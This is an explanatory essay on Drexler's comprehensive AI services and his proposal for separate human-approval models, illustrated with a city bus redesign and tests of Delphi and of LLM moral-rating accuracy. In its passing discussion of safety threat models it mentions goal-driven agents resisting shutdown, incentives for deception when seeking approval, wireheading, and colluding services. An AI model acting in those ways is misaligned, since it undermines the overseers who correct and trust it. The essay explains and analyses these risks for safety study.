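# Models that predict human approval as a separate component in comprehensive AI services

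## What are comprehensive AI services, and who sets their goals?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which many task-focused systems, rather than one all-purpose machine, together provide every capability that people might want. Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then at the University of Oxford. He wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to people who studied the long-term dangers of AI and mostly pictured the end point of the field as a single powerful agent with its own goals. Drexler thought this picture had drifted away from how engineers build AI, and he offered his model both as a description of current practice and as a recommendation to continue it. The proposal includes models that predict human approval and disapproval, which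 other services could consult while they work.

### Bounded tasks

A service is an AI system that does a task for a client, delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. The client may be a person or another program, so a large service can be a client of several smaller ones. Drexler's favourite example is translation, in which the system takes a text, returns it in another language, and stops. In the talk version of *Reframing Superintelligence*, given in London in 2018, he described such a translator as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, and saw no reason to call it an agent however well it worked.

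Limiting a service to one task does not limit what it can know. A system that translates chemistry textbooks will do better if it has learned chemistry, and one that translates novels will do better if it has learned a good deal about human motives. Drexler still expects such a system to remain a translator, because developers select for quality and penalize the use of computing power. Any capacity that does not help with translation uses computing power without improving the result, so strong optimization tends to remove it. Drexler states that this argument requires an objective that is bounded in space, time and scope, and that penalizes resource use and side effects. He considers these conditions natural for services, but somebody still has to choose them. An instruction to raise bus ridership as far as possible forever would meet none of them.

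Drexler's comprehensive AI services include services that build new services. A fixed set of narrow tools would not amount to general intelligence, because someone would eventually bring a task that none of them fits. When that happens, development services build one that does. This is what "comprehensive" means in the name, and it corresponds to "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander (2019) compared AI services to physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately and got better results at each task.

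### The agent that Drexler argues against

The older picture goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". In the version Drexler disputes, a single system does all of this by rewriting itself, and it acts to maximize a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number. An agent with an open-ended goal of this kind has reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both help with nearly any such goal.

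Drexler also expects this improvement, perhaps very fast, but in AI technology as a whole. Researchers already use AI tools to search for better network designs and training settings. As such tools take over more of the research, each advance speeds up the next without any particular system working on itself. Developers would still build agents as products. A self-driving car plans and acts, so most people would call it an agent, but its goal is to reach the passenger's destination, and its task ends on arrival.

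Drexler writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that a world rich in AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) doubted that services would be a competitive alternative to a unified agent, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete. He gave his own essay as an example. Writing it required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to divide that work between an understanding service and a writing service. General-purpose language models have since made this a practical question, though Drexler judged in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* that his abstract model still fitted reality "quite well".

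### Developing a system and applying it

In machine learning, training and acting are mostly separate, whereas people learn and act with the same brain. A training process produces a program, which then does its job, often without changing. Drexler's scheme relies heavily on this separation. Many copies of a service run in many places, and records of their failures and of users' corrections go back to a development service, which trains an upgraded version, tests it and releases it. A fleet of self-driving cars can learn in this way from millions of miles of driving a day, far more than any single car would ever cover.

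Separating training from use helps safety because the system that runs is the one testers examined. A translation system that cannot alter itself, for example, cannot drift from the tested version between one document and the next. The separation also gives people two clear ways to change what a system is for, by changing the request or by changing what developers train it to do. Companies could instead let their systems keep learning while they work. Drexler claims that separation is usually better engineering, so safety and commercial interest favor the same design.

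### Where the goals come from

Drexler writes that building a service starts with understanding its purpose. He names human requests, inferred preferences and feedback from use as guides to that purpose. Inferred preferences are what the client can be assumed to want without having asked for it. Feedback comes once the service is running, and includes whether people complain.

Drexler doesn't think developers need a formal definition of a service's goal. For example, nobody has written down precisely what it means to translate a language, but developers have built systems that translate. They convey the task through example translations, the measure of quality they train on and the limits they set on computing time.

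As a further safeguard for large decisions, he says services should offer options and leave the choice to people. In the London talk he deliberately chose a hard example, a military commander weighing effect on the enemy against civilian deaths and international opinion. He said commanders want to see several good plans with different trade-offs and pick one, rather than have a system guess which trade-off they would accept.

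Ngo thought that pressure for efficiency would gradually end this arrangement. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive, and the separate services may merge into one system with a goal like "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than the others under discussion. In the report, however, Drexler argues that the pressure is weak for the most important decisions. He argues that strategy unfolds slowly enough for people to deliberate, and that leaders who hand over ever larger decisions take on growing risks for shrinking benefits, so most will keep their authority.

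That seems right for heads of government but less obviously right for firms in a crowded market. Even where it holds, it protects only the last step. A leader who picks one of five plans still makes the final decision, but something else produced the plans and chose which five the leader would see.

### A city redesigns its buses

Suppose a city council asks a design service to redraw its network of sixty bus routes. The council requires the new network to cost no more to run than the old one, cut the average journey time by a tenth, and have a stop within 400 metres of every home.

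Drexler's report contains a template for engineering design that fits this case. A conversational layer talks with the councillors and turns their words, sketches and references to the old network into an informal description. A layer beneath it turns the description into technical specifications, which the councillors and the service revise until they look right. The core of the service then generates a draft network, simulates a day's travel on it, scores the result against the objectives and constraints, and repeats. Drexler notes that some of the constraints are "tacit and general".

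The council left most of what it cares about unstated. It did not mention the 5.40 bus that the hospital cleaners catch. It did not say that a stop with two buses a day hardly counts as a stop, or that children should not have to cross the ring road to change buses on the way to school. It also did not say that no single district should bear all the cuts, though a plan that cut only one district's buses would never get through a vote. The council was not careless, because people would struggle to list such conditions beforehand, even though they recognize them when a plan breaks them.

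A draft might withdraw the evening buses from an outlying estate and put the vehicles on the main road into town. Forty evening passengers would lose half an hour each, or 1,200 minutes a day, while six thousand passengers on the main road would save a minute each, or 6,000 minutes a day. The average journey time would fall, the cost would stay level and every home on the estate would be as close to a stop as before, so the draft would satisfy the request better than the existing network. If the forty gave up on the bus altogether, their lost time would no longer be counted in the average and the draft would score better still.

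A councillor who saw this draft would probably object to it, but there are too many drafts for councillors to see them all. With only three choices for each route (keep it, reroute it or withdraw it), sixty routes allow 3⁶⁰ combinations, about 4 × 10²⁸, even without timetable changes. Suppose the service works through as many as it can and finds 4,000 drafts that meet all three conditions. A transport committee that sits for three hours every fortnight has 78 hours a year. At half an hour per draft, which is quick for a whole city's buses, it could review 156 drafts a year and would need more than twenty-five years to review all 4,000.

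The committee could read only the ten drafts with the shortest journey times, but drafts whose savings come from the estate are likely to be among them. It could also add a rule whenever it finds something it dislikes, but someone would have to read a draft to discover the need for each rule, and the next draft might have a fault that no rule covers. Drexler says, without arguing the point at length, that explicit rules and direct instruction "seem inadequate" for tasks that need a broad understanding of human preferences. The bus network is the kind of case that supports his claim.

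So the amount of human attention available limits what such a service can do. In basic AI research, Drexler thinks people can set the objectives and watch for trouble from outside the process without slowing it down. By contrast, many applications that act on the world need repeated rounds of development with people closely involved. He regards this involvement as part of the job, since the purpose of oversight is to get people what they want. Writing about medical research, he calls human attention scarce and suggests using predictions of what people care about to direct it. A city needs predictions because it can't consult its residents on every draft.

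### Stand-ins for what people want

Average journey time is a proxy in this example, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. The council wants a good bus network, and average journey time usually improves when the network does. Alexander, describing a worry of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives a commercial example in which it is easy to tell an AI system to maximize clicks on a website, but much harder to tell it to provide real value to visitors.

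An approval model is an attempt at a better proxy. In the bus example, it is a separate model that takes a description of a draft and predicts how residents and councillors would judge it. It can do this for all 4,000 drafts. If it works, it gives a lower score to the draft that leaves the estate without evening buses, even though nobody told the design service about them. The design service is then a consulting service, which queries the approval model and uses the answer in its own work. The approval model's score is also a proxy, because it stands in for the judgement of people who have not seen the draft and in most cases never will.

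A reward model is similar to the approval model, and the two can be nearly identical internally, but they are used at different stages. Developers train a reward model on human judgements, for instance by showing people two attempts at a task and asking which is better. They then use its scores to train another AI system, so that behaviour which scores well becomes more common. Drexler mentions the technique only in a footnote, which cites a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which a system learned difficult tasks with the help of a learned model of a human observer's approval. A reward model would shape the design service during training, before the council had asked for anything, and its effects would carry over to every city the service worked for. The approval model is used later, to judge a particular draft for a particular city.

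## What did Drexler propose that models of human approval should do?

Drexler proposed that developers train a model on the enormous record of people's opinions of one another's conduct, and let other AI services consult it before they act. He covers the idea in one short section of his 2019 report and mentions it briefly in many others, including those on engineering design and medical research. He describes no working system, but he lists the data such a model could learn from and how other services could use it, and explains why he thinks it would be safe. He also calls it a good candidate for differential technology development, the policy of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

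### Learning from what people have written

The idea came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Drexler quotes him as saying that machines will learn what people approve of by reading as well as watching, because nearly everything ever written concerns "people doing things, and other people having opinions about it".

Russell favoured inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn by watching. An ordinary reinforcement learning system receives a score and searches for behaviour that raises it. An inverse system observes behaviour and infers what score that behaviour seems to raise. Russell's example, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), is a household robot whose owner crawls out of bed, runs a noisy grinder and afterwards seems happy. The robot should learn that people value coffee in the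 morning. But people often act against their own judgement. In an essay for Edge, Russell called them "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed". A robot that watched its owner smoke twenty cigarettes a day could easily conclude that the owner would like another.

Writing helps because it records attitudes along with actions. A court record sets out what somebody did, what the court decided and why. An advice column contains a reader's account of a quarrel and the columnist's opinion on who behaved badly. Drexler's list also includes news, tweets, history, sitcoms, films, CCTV footage, legal codes and moral philosophy. Together these cover millions of person-years of real and imagined life. The imagined part is useful because science fiction includes acts that aren't yet possible. Drexler doesn't discuss how to reconcile such different material. For example, sitcom audiences laugh at conduct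 they would hate in real life, and a legal code from 1850 permits things that most people now condemn.

Even this record has gaps, because people rarely write about what nobody would do. Drexler suggests filling them with a public contest in which participants try to "fool the AI". A participant describes an awkward case, and the model predicts whether people would approve. If the prediction is wrong, developers add the case to the training data with the right answer. In the bus example, someone might describe a network that puts a stop within 400 metres of every home by placing a third of the stops on the hard shoulder of a motorway. No newspaper has condemned this plan, because no city has tried it. People would obviously disapprove of it, but participants will also send in cases on which people disagree, and Drexler wants the model to predict that disagreement too.

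Companies have since trained large language models on much of the material Drexler listed, without a special project to model human approval. In 2023, he wrote that these systems already provide models of human approval, which developers can improve and apply.

Drexler proposed putting what a machine learns about human values in a separate model that predicts human approval. Stuart Russell expected engineers to build the values into the robot itself. He told Quanta Magazine that a household robot has to share a good cross-section of human values, or it might cook the cat when the fridge is empty and the children are hungry. In Drexler's design, the robot's task is still to make dinner, and it consults the approval model to find out whether the family would accept its cooking the cat.

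### Predicting approval and predicting events

Someone who judges a plan usually makes two predictions together, one about what the plan will lead to and one about how people will feel about that. Drexler separates them. His approval model predicts only whether people would approve of an action or event that somebody has described. Something else, such as a traffic simulator, has to predict the event. To estimate approval of a plan with uncertain results, a service would weight the approval of each possible event by that event's probability:

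P(approve | plan) = Σ P(event | plan) × P(approve | event)

In a hypothetical example, a draft plan sends a bus route over a narrow bridge. If traffic keeps moving, 90 per cent of residents will approve, and if the bridge jams every morning, 10 per cent will. The simulator estimates a 5 per cent chance of jams, so expected approval is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 per cent. If the real chance is 40 per cent, expected approval should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 per cent. The forecast is then 28 points too high, even though the approval model was right about both outcomes.

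Drexler acknowledges that an approval model gives little protection against accidents that nobody foresaw. He expects it to do better on consequences that the maker of a plan predicts and intends, including those of "misguided or perverse plans". Such consequences make up much of what AI safety researchers have feared. If an AI system plans to kidnap people for medical experiments, the kidnapping is a step in the plan, so a model that receives the plan can flag it without forecasting anything. The model must receive the real plan, though, because it would give a different score to a summary that mentions only "participant recruitment".

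### Defaults, constraints and questions

Drexler most often describes the model's output as a prior, the statistical term for what one assumes before looking at the evidence in a particular case. A prior fills in what the client leaves out but gives way when the client is explicit. Suppose the council tells its design service to cut the least-used buses. It may mean all of them, or it may assume that every district will keep a last bus home. Drexler does no such arithmetic, but as an illustration, an approval model might give odds of nine to one that the council wants to keep the last buses, while the wording of the instruction is twice as likely if it wants to cut them all. Combining these gives odds of nine to two for keeping the last buses, so the service should keep them. If the council then says that it means the last buses too, that statement might be fifty times likelier if it wants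 to cut them all, and the odds for keeping them fall to nine to a hundred.

For design work, Drexler distinguishes predictions of concern, approval and disapproval. The design service uses predicted concern to raise matters it might otherwise miss, such as when hospital shifts end. It uses predicted approval to set defaults, the standard useful features that nobody thinks to request, like a shelter at a busy stop. It uses predicted disapproval to drop options whose unintended effects are foreseeable and bad enough. The systems that develop services could also turn predicted disapproval into hard or soft constraints. A hard constraint would rule out every network that leaves an estate without evening buses. A soft constraint would count that loss against a network, but a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

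Drexler connects approval models to two earlier proposals. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had suggested building systems that have as little impact as possible beyond their task. Every action has countless side effects, however. Rerouting a bus, for example, changes which roads wear down. A model that predicts what people object to also contains information about which effects they consider significant. Paul Christiano had proposed the approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest. An overseer has time to rate only a few actions, and Drexler thinks a general approval model could help extend those ratings to unfamiliar kinds of work. He therefore does not limit the model to services that only give advice.

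He also wants services to use the model to decide when to ask a person. He argues that even a model that predicts approval poorly should more reliably predict whether people will care. He offers no evidence for this, but it is plausible, because anyone can tell that a plan to move a cemetery will cause strong feelings without knowing how the vote will go. He says a service should seek advice when it expects people to care and can't tell whether they would approve. The design service may be unable to predict whether people would like a new color for the timetables, but few would care, so it just picks one. People would care about losing the estate's evening buses and would almost certainly object, so it drops that idea. They would also care about replacing those buses with minibuses booked by phone, but they might like or dislike the change, so it asks for advice.

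Russell had made a more ambitious suggestion in Edge, that machines should hold an extended conversation with people, and explore their literature and history, before any serious action. Drexler's proposal takes far less human time. Suppose 600 of the 4,000 drafts that meet the council's conditions include the bookable minibuses. The committee would need almost four years of meetings to read them all, but one discussion of minibuses could settle that point for every draft. Because all copies of a service benefit from users' corrections, other cities could also avoid having to answer the same question.

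A design service could build on these uses by asking clients what they want and explaining their options. It could also tell users and regulators about a proposal's risks, and monitor the finished design for unexpected effects.

### Curing cancer without a definition of welfare

Drexler's longest example, medical research, comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. Soares pointed out that this instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping test subjects. It may therefore seem that people must write down everything they value before they can safely hand over such a task.

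Drexler argues that people would be unlikely to organize cancer research as one task for one system. Researchers develop techniques, run experiments and model biological systems, while other people allocate money, manage projects, review proposals and treat patients. These jobs need different skills, and Drexler expects developers to automate them separately. No single service would then have the whole task of curing cancer, and kidnapping patients would not help a service that models how proteins fold.

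Drexler wants strong human oversight of research investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical treatment, which laws and institutional rules typically require already. One service could describe each research proposal by its expected consequences for people, and a model of human concerns could then direct the overseers' attention. For example, an institute's AI systems might produce 2,000 proposals a month when its ethics committee can read only twenty. Most involve cells in dishes, but one would give an untested drug to eleven children and require three extra biopsies from each. The service describes the trial in plain words, the model predicts that people would worry about it, and the proposal goes to the top of the committee's pile.

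This is a sensible use of a predictive model, although people may never read a proposal that the model wrongly predicts to be harmless. But Drexler's answer to Soares depends more on dividing research into bounded jobs, which removes most of the reason for kidnapping, and on the law and the committee, which deal with much of what remains. Drexler adds that separate AI systems should examine the scope and effects of each plan, and argues elsewhere that developers can prevent such systems from colluding. The approval model makes human oversight more efficient. Its failure would be serious, but the other safeguards would remain.

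Allocating money between childhood leukaemia and lung cancer requires comparing benefits to different people, however specialized the work is. Drexler agrees that assessors of competing projects must consider human costs and benefits along with scientific merit, and he leaves final investment decisions to human overseers. He concludes that until someone solves the general problem of aligning AI with human values, it would be wise to avoid tasks that require a solution.

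### Why Drexler thinks the model would be safe

Drexler argues that a predictive model is safe partly because it only takes a description and returns a prediction, much as a translator takes one text and returns another. It has no goal that one answer would serve better than another, so it is not an agent, even if it knows a great deal about people. He warns that similar knowledge would be extremely dangerous in an autonomous corporation that used it to maximize profit without limits.

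That reasoning holds for the model alone but not automatically for a network of services that includes it, and Drexler calls for further study of whether interacting services could behave like an agent. Language models complicate the argument further. In 2023 Drexler conceded that, depending on the prompt, they can readily play an agent with dangerous plans, even though their intelligence emerged without goals. He has kept his underlying view. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he traces people's deep intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every intelligence they had known arose through biological evolution.

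A separate model is also easier to test. Developers could give it ten thousand old planning disputes and compare its predictions with what residents thought at the time. The same test would be harder to interpret for a goal-directed agent, because an agent that needs permission for a plan has a reason to claim that people will like it. Drexler says that testing the component separately avoids this problem, which he attributes to agent-level goals and "potential incentives for deception". Good results would still apply only to the kinds of cases that developers tested.

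Drexler argues that keeping development separate from use can also insulate an approval model from feedback loops, because the model in use cannot modify itself. A system that could rewrite its own standards of approval in software might make them easier to meet each time. Russell described a similar problem to Quanta Magazine, in which a game-playing machine with a robot arm might open the console and alter the part that produces its score. AI researchers call this wireheading.

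This insulation is only partial, because Drexler also wants developers to upgrade services using the reactions of the people they serve. If the model recommends a worse bus service and residents get used to it, their reduced complaints may become training data for the next version. This feedback loop passes through a development team and a round of tests, which gives people a chance to notice it.

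### Tasks too broad to predict

Drexler does not expect useful predictions for every task. He writes that criteria for approval may be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars but "intractable" for tasks that might have broad effects on human affairs. Passengers, pedestrians and police officers mostly agree about what good driving is, but they disagree about taxes, and their views of a tax reform may change between one month and ten years after it.

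A model for wide use would also need to represent what people think of other people's preferences. Some vegetarians don't mind if their neighbours eat meat, while others object. No amount of court records and sitcoms can settle whether a service should give weight to that objection. Drexler expects work on approval models to draw on psychology, sociology, politics, philosophy and economics, but he does not propose a rule for deciding this.

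Drexler makes a smaller claim about broad tasks. He thinks that concrete models of what people find acceptable could greatly reduce the risk of perverse instantiation, in which a system achieves a goal as literally stated but in a way that the person who set it would hate. For example, a model could predict that people would object to a government drugging them into contentment, even if it could not settle tax policy. In the report's introduction, however, Drexler suggests using approval models to guide strategic advice to powerful actors, and few tasks affect human affairs more broadly. The two passages are consistent if the model only rules out atrocities. But most bad strategies are not atrocities, so the model would offer little help with them.

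People's approval can also be a poor guide to what benefits them. Drexler notes that systems that give people what they think they want can do harm, and compares them to foods designed to stimulate appetite. He also warns that bad actors could use approval modelling for their own ends.

### What the consulting service does with the answer

Drexler largely leaves open how a service that consults the model should use its predictions. He calls them priors, defaults, constraints and guides, which would work differently. Suppose the council knows that the outlying estate will be demolished next spring, so evening buses there will soon serve nobody. If the design service treats predicted disapproval of cutting them as a prior, the council can mention the demolition and get a network without those buses. If the service treats it as a hard constraint, no such network will appear among the options,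 and the council may never learn why. Drexler also does not say whether a client's explicit instruction should override a conflicting prediction, or who may change the model when it is wrong.

Drexler also doesn't say whether a service may try to increase the predicted approval of its drafts. His design process already scores each draft, and a developer could easily add predicted approval to the score. The service could then discard the few drafts that people would hate, or it could keep generating drafts to find the one with the highest predicted approval. The uses Drexler describes fit the first approach better, but nothing in his proposal rules out the second. In his 2023 comments, he imagined a system that at least tries to serve people, consults a model of approval and finds that turning the world into paperclips is unacceptable. Such a system has a reason to act on that prediction,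 but Drexler doesn't explain how developers would give the same reason to a service whose only measure of success is journey time.

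## What does an approval model predict, and how accurately?

An approval model predicts people's approval, but its exact target depends on what people are judging, when they judge it, whose judgement counts and how much they know. A model can be accurate on one target and badly wrong on another. In most published tests, the target is the average reaction of adults, usually American, to a short written scenario.

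### Actions, plans and outcomes

Suppose a draft plan for a city's new bus network withdraws the 5.40 bus that the hospital cleaners catch. A councillor who judges that action alone will object. If she judges the whole plan, she may accept it, because it also gives the hospital its own minibus. If she judges the outcome a year later, her view will depend on whether the hospital got the minibus.

People may approve of each part of a plan but reject the whole. For example, a plan might include twelve changes that each add five minutes to a journey from an outlying estate. Residents might put up with any one of them but object to the extra hour from all twelve. A model that scored each change separately would overestimate approval of the plan.

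People also care how an outcome is achieved. Most residents might want their council to balance its transport budget but object if it did so by dismissing forty drivers by text message. Drexler's formula for expected approval gives the right answer here only if the description of the event includes the text messages.

### At once or after reflection

In a hypothetical example, a council wants to turn a parking lane into a bus lane. When a canvasser asks at the door, 35 per cent of residents approve. After an evening studying the traffic figures, 50 per cent approve, and after a year with the bus lane, 65 per cent do. All three figures measure approval correctly, but a model that predicts the first one perfectly will be 30 points below the last.

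Doorstep opinions are easy to collect, so a model will usually have more of them to learn from, but considered opinions are probably more useful to the council. Later opinions are not always better, though, because people get used to bad services, and a service may change what they approve of.

In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, participants preferred deliberation to intuition for complex reasoning tasks. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 gave similar ratings, which differed from the participants' by an average of 0.62 and 0.44 points on an 11-point scale. So a language model can predict that people would rather think a plan over. To predict what they would conclude, it would need opinions from people who had already done so.

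### Whose approval, and on what information

An approval model can predict the approval of everyone affected by a plan, of the people it harms, or of the client, provided that the service specifies whose approval to predict and the training data record who made each judgement. These predictions can differ widely. Suppose a draft bus plan removes the evening buses from an estate, which helps six thousand passengers and harms forty. If all of them judge the plan by their own journey, 99.3 per cent approve, but none of the forty do. The councillors, who are the client, may disagree with the majority, particularly if the estate is in a marginal ward.

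People also judge what they see, which may differ from what is true. A summary might correctly state that every home will have a stop within 400 metres, but omit that some stops will have two buses a day. Residents who approve of the summary could still hate the network. A model may predict their reaction to the summary perfectly, but the council needs to know what they would think if they had heard about the two buses.

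### Approved and good

Even well-informed approval can differ from what is good. Suppose a draft bus plan gives a hostel for asylum seekers a direct route to the town center, and most residents object after reading everything about it. A model that predicts the objection is accurate, but a service that drops the route for that reason has arguably done something wrong. Approval also leaves out people who cannot give it. For example, residents might welcome a fare freeze that uses up the money for new buses, but the passengers of 2045 have no say in that decision.

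Predicting approval is still worthwhile because developers can check the prediction by asking people, whereas they have no comparable way to check a prediction of what is good. But the model learns the public's prejudices along with its good sense, and a more accurate model reproduces both more faithfully.

### Delphi

Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgements of everyday situations, is perhaps the closest thing to Drexler's approval model that researchers have built and tested at scale. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements they combined from four existing collections (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). They started from a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already been trained to answer common-sense questions. A user types a situation, such as "helping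 a friend spread fake news", and Delphi classes it as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, with a short comment like "it's bad".

On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4 reached 79.5 per cent without worked examples in its prompt. The older GPT-3 reached 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent with them.

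These figures come from a fairly lenient test. In the human evaluation, three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority verdict counted. Someone who would have called an act rude may well accept "it's bad" as plausible. For the automatic scores, the researchers merged "good" with "up to you", so those scores mainly measure how well Delphi distinguishes acts people condemn from acts they don't.

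A more demanding experiment added context to simple acts, in 259 situations that the researchers wrote. Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. When context changed the participants' judgement, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5 per cent when the researchers also counted how far it moved. This is encouraging for a service that would query an approval model about plans, because a plan is largely an act with a lot of context, though a plan for a bus network has far more context than these test situations.

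Delphi also made errors that matter for a city. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi predicted disagreement with 1.3 per cent of them (about 105). The rate was 6.07 per cent for groups defined by wealth and class, and poor and homeless people had among the highest rates. When the statements were reworded to say that people *should* have the right, the overall rate dropped to 0.2 per cent. Delphi had apparently learned both how the world treats poor people and how people think it should treat them, and which of the two it predicted depended on the wording.

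Most of the crowdworkers behind the Norm Bank were educated white Americans. Delphi correctly predicted that a kiss on the cheek is a normal greeting in France and rude in Vietnam, but it wrongly predicted that eating with the left hand is normal in India, where people consider it unclean.

The public found more faults after a demo of Delphi went online in 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi accepted spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors also got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and its developers added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also had trouble with unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the developers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red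 light.

These visitors unintentionally ran something like Drexler's public contest to fool the model. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 of the visitors' queries, had at least three annotators check each one, and trained an improved version on the corrections. The new version disagreed with the human rights statements 0.7 per cent of the time, down from 1.3 per cent. The corrections helped, but they removed only about half of the errors.

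Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi describes the judgements of a particular group of people and doesn't prescribe what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of their work, argues that a model that produces moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. This objection is stronger for an approval model inside a design service than for a website that people visit out of curiosity. If the service discards drafts for predicted disapproval before any councillor reads them, the model's description of past opinion becomes a rule about which drafts councillors can consider.

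### Average ratings from language models

General language models can predict moral ratings without Delphi's special training. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 scenarios that people had rated for five earlier papers, on a scale from very immoral (−4) to very moral (4). The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human rating. Most disagreements involved competing loyalties. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't.

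A correlation shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and it can be perfect even when every predicted rating is wrong. If residents give three drafts average ratings of 1, 1.5 and 2, and a model predicts 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is exactly 1. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a milder case. Matthew Grizzard's team compared how GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model and 940 people rated 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower. One model used only nine different scores and the other sixteen, while the human averages took 57 different values.

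If the bus service drops every draft with predicted approval below −2, a model that exaggerates will make it drop too many. If it ranks its 4,000 drafts with a model that gives only sixteen different scores, at least 250 of them will get the same score.

The correlation also depends on how much the scenarios differ. Suppose the model's rating equals the true average plus a random error of about 0.8 points. If the scenarios range from murder to charity and their true averages have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 2.5 points, the correlation is 2.5 / √(2.5² + 0.8²), or 0.95. Bus networks that meet the same three conditions differ much less. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.8²), or 0.53. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a model could match people almost perfectly on moral scenarios and still predict poorly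 which of two drafts residents would prefer.

Later models do better on ordinary conduct. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared how closely AI models and individual participants came to the average rating of appropriateness for 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5 came closer than every participant. But all the models made systematic errors, and the errors were correlated, so a city that consulted three different models as a precaution might get the same mistake from all of them.

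### Changing a few words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the high correlations depended on familiar wording. They took 30 of the 464 scenarios and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. About 400 Americans (374 after exclusions) rated either the original or the altered versions. The researchers gave both versions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and CENTAUR, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

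On the old versions of the scenarios, the models' ratings had correlations of between 0.97 and 0.99 with human ratings. On the new versions, the correlations fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.64 for Llama and 0.61 for CENTAUR. Rewording the scenarios moved the average human rating by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

| Scenario, with the change | People, before | GPT-4o-mini, before | People, after | GPT-4o-mini, after |
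|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 | −3.90 | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 | −3.96 | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair cross → into a busy intersection | 3.32 | 3.76 | 1.76 | 3.60 |

In the wheelchair scenario, people also gave a positive rating to helping a man into busy traffic, probably because many of them mistook it for a familiar good deed. If so, the average human rating reflects a first reaction that the same people would take back on a second reading, and a model that predicted that rating exactly would reproduce their mistake.

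Three years after the original study, Dillion, Liu and colleagues replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) that many of the changed scenarios made little sense, such as one in which a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. They wrote 72 new variations that changed how much help or harm an act caused, how vulnerable the victim was or whether the act was intentional. A representative sample of 727 Americans rated these and 72 originals for morality and for how confusing they were. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5, and report that models match people better on scenarios that people find clear and can predict which ones people will find confusing.

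That objection is fair for the kitten, but it doesn't explain the prisoners or the beard, which are clear cases. GPT-4o-mini's small size and 2024 release may matter more. Still, newer models aren't necessarily closer to people. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, researchers gave models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare and measured how far their choices were from people's. The distance was 0.6 for a GPT-4 version from January 2024 and 0.9 to 1.0 for most of the newer GPT-4o and o1 models.

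The approval model for the bus service should be tested on small changes in wording that matter to residents. For example, adding "until March" to "the estate keeps its evening buses" would greatly change how residents react.

### When people disagree

A single score doesn't show how much people disagree. On the −4 to 4 scale, an average of 0 could mean that everyone is indifferent to a plan, or that half the city loves it and the other half hates it. An approval figure of 50 per cent could mean that half of the residents would approve, or that the model has no information about what residents think.

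Training often discards disagreement among annotators. If three annotators out of five call an act acceptable and the developers keep only the majority label, the model learns that the act is acceptable. When Jiang and colleagues collected hard cases from Delphi's visitors, they separated those on which all five annotators agreed from the rest, but they scored both groups against the majority label.

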